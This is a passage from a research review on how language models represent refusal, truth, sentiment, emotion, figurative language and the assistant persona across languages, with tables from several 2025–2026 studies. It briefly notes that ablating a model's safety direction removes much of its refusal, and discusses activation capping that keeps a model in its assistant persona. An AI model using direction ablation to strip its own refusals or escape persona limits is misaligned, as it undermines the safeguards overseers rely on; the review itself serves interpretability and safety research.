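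The claim also assumes that a translated English prompt represents harm in the other language. In Wang and colleagues' back-translation check, similarity to the English originals ranged from 91 out of 100 for Dutch to 72 for Yoruba, with Thai at 82. Even an accurate translation keeps the subject matter of the original. One prompt asks for a defamatory article about a US president, and its Thai translation is still about American politics. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) argues that translated benchmarks inherit their categories of harm from English, and *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) criticises them for lacking culture-specific harms. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites evidence that some harms change meaning in translation. PolyRefuse therefore tests whether models treat the same, mostly English-derived harms alike in 14 languages, not whether they recognise harms that speakers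 of those languages would add.

The harmless prompts may also make the languages look more alike. Ordinary Alpaca instructions differ from the harmful prompts in topic and style as well as harmfulness, and *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) argues that such easy contrasts hide weaker representations of harm in some languages. This probably doesn't explain all of the similarity, because the harmfulness directions in Sarvam-30B had high cosines across languages even when the harmless prompts closely matched the harmful ones.

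Refusal may depend on more than one direction. When Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests they had declined for other reasons, such as missing information. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal more than random ones do and barely affect one another. Wang and colleagues compared only one direction per language, so other parts of the refusal mechanism could differ between languages without changing their results.

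## Truth directions across languages

Truth is harder to test than refusal, which is a behaviour researchers can count, because studies use similar words for different quantities. A truth direction is supposed to separate true statements from false ones in the text a model reads, whoever wrote it. A hallucination detector predicts whether the model's own answer is wrong, which it can do without any representation of truth, for instance by detecting that the model is unsure. The model's answer when asked whether a statement is true is a third quantity, and it can be wrong even if the activations separate true statements from false ones.

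Translation makes these differences larger, because a translated statement keeps its truth value but the model's answers may not stay correct. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but gave other towns in Hindi and Bengali. For a truth probe, the statement "The capital of Irion County is Mertzon" has the same label in all four languages, whereas for a hallucination detector, the model's answers are labelled right in English and German and wrong in Hindi and Bengali.

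### Early transfer and the role of wording

In an early study, Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on other topics, such as the sizes of numbers, also identified true statements about Spanish vocabulary, written in English in the form "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". Because the statements were in English, the result shows transfer to a new topic and not to Spanish text.

A probe could also score well by learning which words occur in true statements. To test this, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained text classifiers on counts of short character and word sequences, without any activations. Within the two datasets that compare numbers, these classifiers reached an accuracy of 0.97–0.99, so a probe's high accuracy there is little evidence that it detects truth. After training on both number datasets, the text classifiers scored 0.49 on the Spanish vocabulary statements,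 about chance, while the published probes reached 0.97. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated vocabulary statements, the text classifiers scored 0.50 and the probes 0.96–0.99.

Wording therefore doesn't explain this transfer. The baseline was easy to beat, though, because its classifier was trained only on number words, which include almost none of the words in the vocabulary statements. Wording could help transfer more between English and German, where many place names are identical, so each test of transfer needs its own baseline.

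In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues separated a general truth direction from a second direction that reverses when a statement is negated. A probe fitted only on statements without "not" can mix the two and then fail on negated ones. The general direction also distinguished true from false statements when they were translated into German. This is more direct evidence of a shared truth direction, but German is closely related to English and has plenty of training text.

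### The gap between the probe and the answer

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, covering eight models and eight languages. It uses 1,500 short claims, such as "Colorado shares border with Wyoming". Half are true, and nearly three-quarters are about twin cities, shared borders or official languages. The prompt asked, in the language of the claim, whether the claim was true, and the researchers measured how much more likely the model was to output TRUE than FALSE as the next token.

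They also trained a logistic-regression probe for each language and layer on half of the claims and tested it on the other half. The table gives the AUROC of the answers and of the probe at the best layer. The extra loss is the gap by which the answers' AUROC falls below the probe's outside English, minus the same gap in English.

| Model | English: answer | English: probe | Other languages: answer | Other languages: probe | Extra loss |
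|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 0.857 | 0.923 | 0.740 | 0.893 | 0.087 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.834 | 0.927 | 0.704 | 0.857 | 0.060 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.878 | 0.941 | 0.838 | 0.928 | 0.027 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.888 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.931 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.860 | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.885 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.931 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 0.875 | 0.942 | 0.830 | 0.891 | −0.006 |
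| Llama-70B | 0.879 | 0.948 | 0.865 | 0.935 | 0.001 |

The paper gives 0.861 for DeepSeek's answers in other languages, but that is the average without Arabic. The table uses all seven languages.

The models' answers have an average AUROC of 0.870 in English and 0.819 in the other languages. About half of this gap is already present in the probes, which fall from 0.935 to 0.910. The other half arises between the activations and the answer. Llama-3B and Mistral-7B account for three-quarters of this second loss, and the three largest models have almost none. The most extreme case is Llama-3B in Arabic, where the answers have an AUROC of 0.523, barely above chance, while the probe reaches 0.871. The idea that a model encodes the truth but fails to express it outside English therefore mainly fits the smaller models.

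A technical fault could have created a much larger gap. DeepSeek's tokenizer at first discarded all non-Latin text, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt was empty. The Chinese score rose from 0.501 to 0.855 after Ahmad and colleagues fixed this.

Each language had its own probe, so the results show that truth can be decoded in every language, but they don't show that the languages share a direction. The comparison between probes and answers also favours the probes, because each one learned from 750 labelled claims in the same few sentence patterns. Even in English, the probe scored 0.066 higher than the answers. There was no wording-only baseline, so some of the probes' success could come from regularities in how the dataset pairs names.

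### Why the angle did not explain the gap

The gap does not seem to come from the angle between the truth direction and the output direction, along which the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE changes. An earlier version of the study attributed the gap to this angle being close to 90° outside English. When Ahmad and colleagues measured it on a separate set of 570 claims, it was close to 90° in every language, including English, where the answers were good. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular.

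The angle also leaves out two quantities that affect the answer. If t is the difference-of-means direction for truth, u is the output direction scaled to length one, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores within each class, the separation is

(u · t) / σ

Suppose t is 40 units long and at an angle of 87° to u (a cosine of 0.05). The class means are then 2 units apart along u. The AUROC is 0.998 if σ is 0.5 but only 0.64 if σ is 4, although the angle is the same.

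A better explanation is that the activations as a whole are rotated relative to those for English. For example, if the model's answer depended only on the first coordinate, but truth in Arabic changed only the second, an Arabic probe would be perfectly accurate while the model's answers were at chance. Rotating the Arabic activations by 90 degrees would correct the answers.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the activation at the last token of the prompt, at three layers chosen for each language:

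h′ = (h − μ_ℓ)R + μ_en

Here μ_ℓ and μ_en are the mean activations in the other language and in English, and R is the rotation that best maps the activations for the claims onto those for their English translations. R is computed in the same way that Zhou and colleagues used to align separately trained models. Truth labels were used to help choose the layers, but not to compute R.

The average AUROC of non-English answers rose from 0.820 to 0.853, about two-thirds of the way to the English score. (The paper reports 75%, but its calculation again appears to omit Arabic for DeepSeek.) For Llama-3B in Arabic, AUROC rose from 0.523 to 0.841. Fitting R on claims paired with the wrong translations lowered the average to 0.621, so the gain depends on pairing claims that have the same content. The change is reversible and adds no information about which claims are true, so the later layers must have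 made better use of information that was already there.

Moving the mean alone gave 0.834, and rotating alone gave 0.844. If the later layers were linear, moving the mean could not change the ranking of the claims. The language offset therefore changes what the later layers compute, in addition to shifting a threshold.

The correction may partly fix something other than how the models use truth. The models had to answer with the English words TRUE and FALSE in every language. After an Arabic prompt, a small model might be about to produce an Arabic word, and moving its activation closer to the English activations could fix that. Scoring the Arabic words for "true" and "false" would test this. Mistral-7B's score in Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896 with the correction, well above its English score of 0.834, so the correction doesn't simply restore English performance.

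Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, measured the output in a way that needs no answer word. They compared how probable a model finds the same statement y after a text that introduces it as factual (q₁) and after one that introduces it as non-factual (q₀):

E(y) = log q₁(y) − log q₀(y)

The study tested models with 0.6–14 billion parameters on 48,680 statements, translated so that each appears in all eight languages. The average AUROC was 0.78 in English, 0.70–0.73 in five other European languages, 0.60 in Thai and 0.58 in Hindi. So the output can be poor at separating true from false statements outside English, even when the model doesn't have to choose between TRUE and FALSE. The average calibration error was lower in Hindi (0.06) than in English (0.16), but only because scores close to 0.5 look well calibrated when about half of the statements are true.

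Srey and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to match E for each Hindi statement to E for its English original, without using Hindi truth labels. On held-out Hindi statements, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71, compared with 0.88 in English. Matching both likelihoods to their English values, instead of only their difference, did not help. The gain suggests that the model's Hindi output did not reflect all the relevant information in the model. But the training could also have taught the model how Hindi names correspond to English ones, and the experiment can't separate these effects without probes.

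### Hallucination detectors in a second language

Studies of hallucination detectors have found less transfer between languages. Datta and colleagues asked four Mistral and Llama models, with 7–70 billion parameters, about capitals, countries and official languages. They used about 2,500 questions of each kind in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, as well as multiple-choice questions in every language except Urdu. They then trained small neural networks to detect hallucinations from the attention scores or activations of the last layer at the first token of the answer.

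The models answered 77% of the questions about capitals correctly in English and about 25% in Urdu. The table gives the approximate average AUROC of the attention-based detectors on these questions.

| Detector's training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

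A detector trained in English performed close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, although the models' internal signals were almost as informative in those languages as in German. Training on pooled data from all the tested languages recovered nearly all of the lost performance. This is useful in practice but weak evidence of a shared signal, because the pooled data included labelled answers in every tested language, and a neural network could have learned a separate rule for each.

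*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found that how well a detector of incorrect answers transferred between English and Arabic varied greatly by model. The study used 772 questions in both languages from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was correct. The detector was a neural network that used the probabilities of the generated tokens and measures of how much the activations and attention changed between layers, rather than the activations themselves. The table gives its AUROC.

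| Model | English only | Arabic only | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

In Phi-4-mini, the English detector worked as well on Arabic answers as the Arabic detector did. In SILMA-9B, the English detector did no better than chance on Arabic answers. Each test used fewer than 200 questions, so the standard error near chance is about 0.04. SILMA's scores below 0.5 are therefore not good evidence that the signal reverses, but the difference between the two models is too large to be sampling error.

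Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, found that detection got steadily worse in languages with less training text. For Mistral-7B on the HaluEval benchmark, the AUROC was 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla (Bengali) and 0.79 in Amharic. The labels apply to answers supplied by the dataset, not the model's own, which makes the task closer to judging statements. But it is unclear from the description whether the detector was trained on English alone, so the figures may not measure transfer. The detector also combined several neural networks with six other classifiers. It could have used differences in style between the correct and incorrect answers, so a baseline using only the wording would be especially useful.

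The best transfer results come from text that mixes Hindi and English. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, took 2,242 Hindi questions with accompanying passages and used a dictionary to replace content words, such as nouns and verbs, with English ones, aiming for 40% of them. In three models with 7–8 billion parameters, linear probes trained on English answers had an AUROC of 0.88–0.94 on the mixed text, and probes trained on Hindi reached 0.94–0.99. Hindi's advantage is expected, because the mixed sentences keep Hindi grammar and most of the Hindi words.

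However, Singh labelled an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with a reference answer from the passage. By this measure, Mistral-7B was faithful in 61% of the English cases but in only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi ones. Since the answers can be found in the passage, such a low rate suggests that the label depends on more than faithfulness. A correct answer would count as unfaithful if it was too long, or in English instead of Hindi. A probe could do well by detecting long answers, which lower the overlap in any language. With only 17 positive examples in Hindi, a high AUROC is also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

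### Task, label, model or language?

Comparisons within a single study help to separate the causes because the rest of the method stays the same. The task clearly affects transfer. When Datta and colleagues moved the attention-based detectors from English to German, the AUROC fell by 20–25% on the factual questions but by only 9% on the multiple-choice ones. A multiple-choice answer starts with a letter from A to D, while a free answer usually starts with a word in the target language. The detectors used the last layer, where the model prepares that word and the three-stage hypothesis predicts little sharing between languages. A detector trained on middle layers might therefore have transferred better.

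The detectors also lost more performance in Hindi than in German on all five tasks. But the models answered far fewer questions correctly in Hindi, so the larger loss may be due more to how many answers were wrong, and why, than to how the models represent correctness in Hindi.

The choice of model had a large effect in the Arabic study, which used the same questions and type of detector for all six models. The two models built mainly for Arabic transferred worst. However, some failures occurred without a change of language. When Alansari and colleagues trained ALLaM's detector on a different Arabic dataset, its AUROC on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions fell from 0.65 to 0.44, below the 0.51 it reached after training in English. If a detector fails on new questions in its own language, its results provide little evidence about whether two languages share a signal.

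Labels based on the model's own answers can make transfer harder, because the same question may have opposite labels in two languages. Even so, the English probes that Paganelli and colleagues trained to predict success on maths problems transferred well. However, numerical answers are easier to mark than names with several spellings. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, and their manual checks agreed with this rule in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. Marking errors lower every score somewhat, but detectors trained in Hindi still reached 0.70, so these errors can't be the main reason English detectors scored 0.54.

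The form of the detector is another likely cause. A language offset cannot change how a linear probe ranks answers within one language, but it can change how a neural network ranks them. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, x), where x is 3 for a right answer in English and 1 for a wrong one. If the offset lowers both values by 5 in Urdu, the unit outputs 0 for both answers and no longer distinguishes them. Datta and colleagues could separate this effect from a real difference in the signal by subtracting each language's mean before applying the English detector, or by using a linear detector.

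The poor transfer results come mostly from nonlinear detectors of a model's own errors, so they don't contradict a shared truth direction. But the evidence for such a direction is narrow, because the German test covers a single language close to English. None of these studies fitted a linear truth direction on English statements and tested it on Hindi or Urdu translations in the middle layers, with a wording-only baseline. That experiment would address the disagreement most directly.

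### Universal and local questions

Such a test also needs statements that are equally true in every language, which translation alone does not guarantee. Alansari and colleagues dropped 45 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions because they did not translate clearly into Arabic or lost their intended meaning.

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras et al., 2025) evaluated 12 open models on TruthfulQA in English and in professional translations into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The models were most truthful in English and least truthful in Basque, which has the least training text of the five languages, but the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. The models answered questions about universal knowledge more reliably across languages than questions that depend on a place or time.

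Some questions are universal, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds, and have the same answer in any language. Others are local. Whether something is legal may depend on the country the speaker has in mind, and a Spanish question could reasonably be about Spain where an English one is about the United States. If a truth probe fails on the legal question, the model may be representing a different, culture-bound fact rather than encoding truth differently. Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested answers rather than activations, but their distinction between universal and local questions could improve studies of truth directions. Researchers could fit and test a direction on universal questions and report results for local ones separately.

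## Sentiment, emotion and figurative language directions

Researchers can fit a sentiment direction using only a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, which are easier to translate than the labelled statements needed for a truth direction. Such statements are scarce outside English. Steering with a sentiment direction is also simple to test, because a reader can judge whether the model's text has become more positive.

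### Sentiment directions from word lists

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) used a lexicon of English words that people rated for pleasantness from 0 to 1, along with automatic translations into ten other languages. Words rated above 0.8 formed the positive class, and words rated below 0.2 formed the negative class. The researchers averaged each word's activations over its tokens and took the difference between the two classes' means at every layer. They built one direction from the English words alone and another from the pooled words of all 11 languages.

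Adding the whole vector often made the models write gibberish, so the researchers used a classifier to pick out the coordinates that best separated positive from negative words, and changed only those. Three models with 3–4 billion parameters then continued 1,000 neutral sentences in each language, such as "He turned on the computer", once with positive and once with negative steering. A continuation counted as a success if OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified it as having the intended sentiment and a language detector detected the right language. The table gives the success rate with the English direction, followed by the rate with the pooled direction.

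| Languages | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, German, Chinese, Japanese | 88.2% → 87.0% | 41.8% → 40.7% | 43.8% → 42.8% |
| Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque | 69.3% → 71.8% | 20.9% → 23.4% | 25.1% → 26.5% |
| Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese | 39.3% → 41.3% | 5.6% → 5.9% | 7.2% → 6.6% |

Laurent and colleagues conclude that pooling helps mid- and low-resource languages. The evidence is fairly consistent for mid-resource languages, but for low-resource languages only Gemma's gain is statistically significant. Most of that gain comes from Hausa, where the success rate rose from 54.6% to 58.9%, while Javanese hardly changed. The largest loss was for Chinese in Qwen, where the rate fell from 53.4% to 48.0%.

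The success rate can hide opposite changes in sentiment and language. For Sundanese in Gemma, pooling raised the share of continuations with the right sentiment from 56.8% to 63.7%, but lowered the share in the right language from 50.3% to 46.1%. The sentiment labels are also less reliable in languages like Sundanese. In Javanese, a native speaker agreed with 78% of GPT-4.1's labels, compared with 97% agreement in an English check.

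The pooled list includes words from the language being steered, and the experiment did not include steering with a direction built from that language alone. A gain in Hausa could therefore come from the Hausa words in the pool rather than from the other ten languages.

### Why near-identical vectors can act differently

The cosine between the pooled direction and each single-language direction, averaged over layers, was 0.982–0.997 in Gemma. In Qwen it was 0.985 for Chinese and 0.937 for Javanese. In Llama it was above 0.99 for English, German, Chinese and Indonesian, and 0.970 for Javanese. Vectors this similar should normally have almost the same effect.

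However, these cosines compare the full vectors, and the models received only the selected coordinates. In Gemma, the full vectors reach lengths above 10,000, while the selected part peaks at about 500. If these lengths applied at the same layer, the selected part would account for 0.25% of the squared length. Two full vectors could then have a cosine of 0.995 even if their selected parts pointed in opposite directions.

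The coordinates selected for the English and pooled directions also differed, with an overlap ratio of at most 0.34 in one middle layer of each model. Laurent and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for the English direction and 0.75 or 1 for the pooled one, because the English direction often produced incoherent text in other languages at higher strengths. They attribute this to the English direction's length. In Llama, the Chinese sentiment direction has a length of about 24 and the Javanese one less than 5, so a change that suits one language may be too large for another even if the directions are parallel.

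One experiment, on Hausa in Gemma, separates some of these causes. The English direction's success rate rose from 54.6% to 56.1% when it was given the pooled direction's length and strength, and to 56.5% when it also used the pooled direction's layers and coordinates. The pooled direction's 58.9% was not significantly higher than this, but the gap in sentiment alone, 61.4% against 64.4%, was significant (p = 0.037). The direction itself may therefore matter, but this is a small effect in one language and one model.

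Laurent and colleagues did not compare the cosines with those of unrelated vectors, so it is unclear how much of the similarity comes from sentiment. Word length could produce some of it, if the tokenizer splits unpleasant words into more pieces than pleasant ones in every language. The lexicon also rates words for arousal and dominance, so researchers could use those ratings to build control directions from the same words and compare their cosines.

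Averages can also have high cosines when individual examples differ widely, as Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed within English in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4o to write positive and negative accounts of 221 events in four tones and for four audiences. In three models, the average positive–negative difference for new events had a cosine of 0.953–0.975 with the direction fitted on other events. But that direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical single difference.

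Averaging explains most of this contrast. Suppose the shared direction holds a fifth of each difference's squared length and the rest is independent from one example to the next. The average of 132 differences, which is 33 test events in four tones, then has a cosine of

√(0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8/132)) ≈ 0.985

with the shared direction. So an average can look almost purely like sentiment when four-fifths of each example is something else.

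After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still detect tone in what remained. Steering Llama along the tone components produced the better match to the intended tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and the text kept the requested sentiment 98.7% of the time. A small difference between an English and a pooled sentiment direction could also affect the output, although nobody has identified what that difference represents.

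### Emotion spaces in several languages

Studies of emotion use finer categories than positive and negative. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used synthetic English sentences, rewritten to express different emotions, to find the directions along which the activations varied most. They then compared this reference set with eight human-written datasets in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French, ranging from Reddit comments to eighteenth-century plays.

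The first measure was the cosine between an emotion's mean activation in a dataset and its mean in the reference set. In Llama-3.1-8B, this averaged 0.84 for both the English and the non-English datasets. In the instruction-tuned version, the averages were 0.93 and 0.94, respectively. Changing the language therefore seems to add little to the difference between synthetic and human-written text. But the averages cover only matching emotions. If Hindi anger also had a cosine of 0.84 with synthetic joy, the similarity would not be specific to anger.

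The languages were also compared only with the reference set, not with each other. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.84 with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as 2 × 0.84² − 1 = 0.41.

A second measure was the error that remained after fitting a linear map from each dataset's activations to the reference activations with the same emotion labels. Such a map can rotate and stretch the space, so a small error does not mean that the original directions agreed.

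Reichman and colleagues also checked whether distances between examples were preserved, using maths problems for comparison. In the instruction-tuned Llama, distances in the emotion datasets were on average 0.8–1.0 times those in the reference set, compared with 29 times for the maths problems. The squared error in the distances was 0.28 for the maths problems and 0.22 for the emotion datasets, so this measure hardly distinguishes emotional text from maths.

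To steer the model, they trained a small network for each emotion to shift activations within the emotional subspace. The share of texts that Llama labelled with the target emotion rose from 9% to 83% in English and from 8% to 84% in the other languages. Because they trained the networks to produce these labels, the result is weak evidence that one fixed direction works in every language. The result also covers only how Llama labels texts, which may differ from the emotion it expresses in its own writing.

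In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built separate emotion spaces for English and Chinese. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten closely associated words and collected the sparse-autoencoder features active on them. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese, each about half of the 16,384 available. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 4,000 features.

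They then trained a network for each language to compress the features into three dimensions. All three dimensions correlated with people's ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense it is). But the networks used the emotion labels during training, and separating words for anger from words for joy tends to separate unpleasant words from pleasant ones. They also trained the two networks independently, so the English and Chinese dimensions might correspond to different features.

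To compare the languages directly, Wu and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words from the words' features. The features common to both emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the full set, and much better than features in neither space. The comparison with features in neither space is lenient, because features that no emotion word activates may rarely respond to any single word.

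Models trained on English or Chinese ratings also predicted ratings in the other language without a map between the two, but less accurately than models trained in the same language. This transfer is better evidence of a shared representation than the matching valence and arousal structure. The loss of accuracy could come from the features or from differences in how English and Chinese speakers rate the same word.

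### Steering towards figurative language

Idioms rarely survive translation, so directions for figurative language might transfer poorly between languages. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding a direction from one language while the model wrote in another. They fitted each direction on up to 500 figurative sentences and as many literal image captions, scaled it to a fixed length, and added it at one layer while the model processed a new caption to continue. The prompt did not mention figurative language. A DeepSeek model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure of speech, and it agreed with a human annotator on 93.5% of 800 English and Chinese outputs.

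Steering within a single language raised the rate in all 24 combinations of model and language, while random vectors had little effect. For German in Qwen3-8B, the rate was 7.8% without steering, 7.6% with random vectors and 20.2% with the German directions.

Each of the four models had 102 cross-language comparisons, 408 in total. Metaphor, idiom and irony each had 30 ordered pairs of languages, and sarcasm had 12 because it had data in only four of the six languages.

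| Category | Comparisons | Without steering | With steering | Significant increases | Significant decreases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 | 4 |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 | 0 |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 | 2 |
| All | 408 | 12.1% | 20.4% | 233 | 6 |

Metaphor accounts for about three-fifths of the total gain. Average gains were 11–12 percentage points in the two Qwen models, 6.4 in Ministral and 3.5 in Llama.

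In Qwen3-8B, cross-language steering raised the share of outputs with the intended figure of speech from 8.5% to 20.0%, but it also raised the share of mostly incoherent outputs from 1.5% to 20.9%. Counting only outputs that were at least partly coherent, the rate of the intended figure still doubled, to 17.9%.

On English and Chinese prompts, directions averaged from the wrong categories in other languages gave 73% of the gain that directions averaged from the right category gave. In Llama and Ministral, both kinds of direction worked about equally well.

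To test metaphor directions that don't rely on a contrast with image captions, Liu and colleagues had the DeepSeek model write pairs of metaphorical and literal sentences with the same meaning, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and a literal version about emotional hurt. With 50 pairs per language, the Chinese direction raised the rate of metaphor in Qwen3-8B's English output from 30% to 83%, and the English direction raised it in Chinese output from 49% to 83%. This suggests that metaphor directions can transfer between languages without the caption contrast. The test was small, though, and the same DeepSeek model wrote the pairs and judged the outputs.

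### When the shared component is enough

Pooling cancels much of what is specific to each language, so the average of the other languages' directions often steered as well as the native one. The residual left after removing that shared part steered less well. The results are less uniform within a single category, as the table shows for metaphor in Qwen3-8B, with gains in percentage points.

| Output language | Native direction | Average of other languages | Residual |
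|---|---|---|---|
| English | +29.6 | +53.8 | −7.6 |
| Spanish | +15.0 | +46.6 | −8.8 |
| German | +15.0 | +45.0 | −1.4 |
| Chinese | +37.2 | +39.6 | +30.4 |
| Italian | +55.8 | +27.8 | +48.0 |
| Bengali | −0.4 | −3.2 | −1.2 |

In English, Spanish and German, the shared component seems to produce all of the useful effect, and the rest of the native direction (the residual) weakens it. In Italian, the residual works almost as well as the full native direction and much better than the average. In the other three models, the residual also raised the rate of metaphor in Italian and lowered it in English and Spanish.

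This may reflect a difference between the collections rather than the languages. The English and Spanish metaphors came from the same collection, while the Italian ones came from a different archive. A residual contains whatever distinguishes one language's examples from the others', including their topics and style, which can vary between collections. Fitting directions on two collections in the same language would separate these explanations.

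### Languages as sources and as targets

A language's directions can work well in other languages even when directions from those languages work poorly in it. The table gives each language's average gain as a source, when its directions steer output in the other five languages, and as a target, when directions from those five steer its output. Gains are in percentage points, with metaphor, idiom and irony weighted equally.

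| Language | Qwen3-8B: source | Qwen3-8B: target | Ministral-3-8B: source | Ministral-3-8B: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.2 | 20.4 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Chinese | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Bengali | 22.6 | −0.7 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 9.5 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Italian | 16.5 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| German | 6.7 | 19.4 | 5.9 | 11.6 |

Bengali is the best source in both models, but part of its lead in Qwen comes from how the averages are calculated. Every source's average except Bengali's includes Bengali output, which hardly responds to steering. Leaving Bengali out as a target would raise Italian's average as a source to about 21, close to Bengali's 22.6. Bengali directions still transfer at least as well as most others, so Qwen must represent something about figurative Bengali that is useful in other languages.

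Qwen3-8B's Bengali output probably responds weakly to steering because the model is weaker at writing Bengali. When the prompt explicitly asked for a figure of speech, Qwen3-8B produced it 20.8% of the time in Bengali, compared with 62.5% in English and 65.7% in German. Ministral produced it 61.1% of the time in Bengali, and its Bengali output also responded better to steering. The Bengali results are somewhat uncertain because the judge was less accurate at recognising metaphors in Bengali than in any of the other five languages.

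## Assistant persona and tool-use directions

A chat model normally answers as a helpful AI assistant, but on request it will play a character such as a pirate, a ghost or a lawyer. The difference between answering as itself and playing a character also corresponds to a direction in its activations. This difference is broader than the one between positive and negative sentiment, because a character can change a reply's style, its opinions and who the speaker claims to be.

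### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this contrast in three open models with 27–70 billion parameters. They gave each model instructions to play 275 characters, asked 240 questions under five versions of each instruction, and averaged the activations over the tokens of the replies. They also asked the same questions without assigning a character. The Assistant Axis is

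v = μ_default − μ_roles

where μ_default is the mean activation when the model answers as itself and μ_roles is the average of the characters' means. Only replies that fully play the role count, as judged by another language model.

The Assistant Axis is close to the direction along which the characters vary most. In all three models, that direction ran from figures such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity, and stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

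### The axis in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using fewer roles and questions. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the original, so the smaller sample made little difference. The other languages' axes had a mean cosine of 0.743 with the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili (about 0.41 after correcting for noise) to 0.911 for Spanish.

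Languages with more text online had axes that were longer and closer to the English one. The table gives the rank correlations with Common Crawl share, including for two models with less multilingual training.

| Model | Cosine with the English axis | Length of the axis | Default state's position along the English axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.774 | 0.904 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.862 |
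| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.482 | 0.529 | 0.657 |

A short axis means that playing a character changes the activations less. This trend arises partly because activations in low-resource languages are smaller overall. Dividing each axis by the typical activation length in its language lowers the correlation in Qwen from 0.904 to 0.820.

Yoo and colleagues found that tokenizer fertility predicted the cosine even after they accounted for Common Crawl share, while similarity to English vocabulary did not. Fertility's correlation with the cosine was −0.875, stronger than that of Common Crawl share, and both remained significant in the same regression. Their effects are hard to separate because a language with little text usually also gets few tokens of its own.

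The axes still have recognisable content in common. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at one layer affects the final layer and expresses the result as words. For 26 of the 31 languages, the word that best matched the assistant end was "recommendations" or "policies". At the role-playing end, a Chinese word for "eternal" was among the ten best matches for 27 languages.

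### Limits calibrated in English

To stop a model from drifting out of its usual persona, Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping. With u as the axis scaled to length one and τ as a lower limit, the activation becomes

h′ = h + max(0, τ − h · u) u

Only activations below the limit change, and they move up to it. Lu and colleagues set this limit, τ, at the 25th percentile of the scores in their calibration replies.

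In Qwen3-32B, the average default activation was above this limit in English and below it in all 30 other languages. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter ordinary answers in every other language, most of all in those with the least training text. Yoo and colleagues compared positions but did not examine a capped model's replies, so the effect on answers is unknown.

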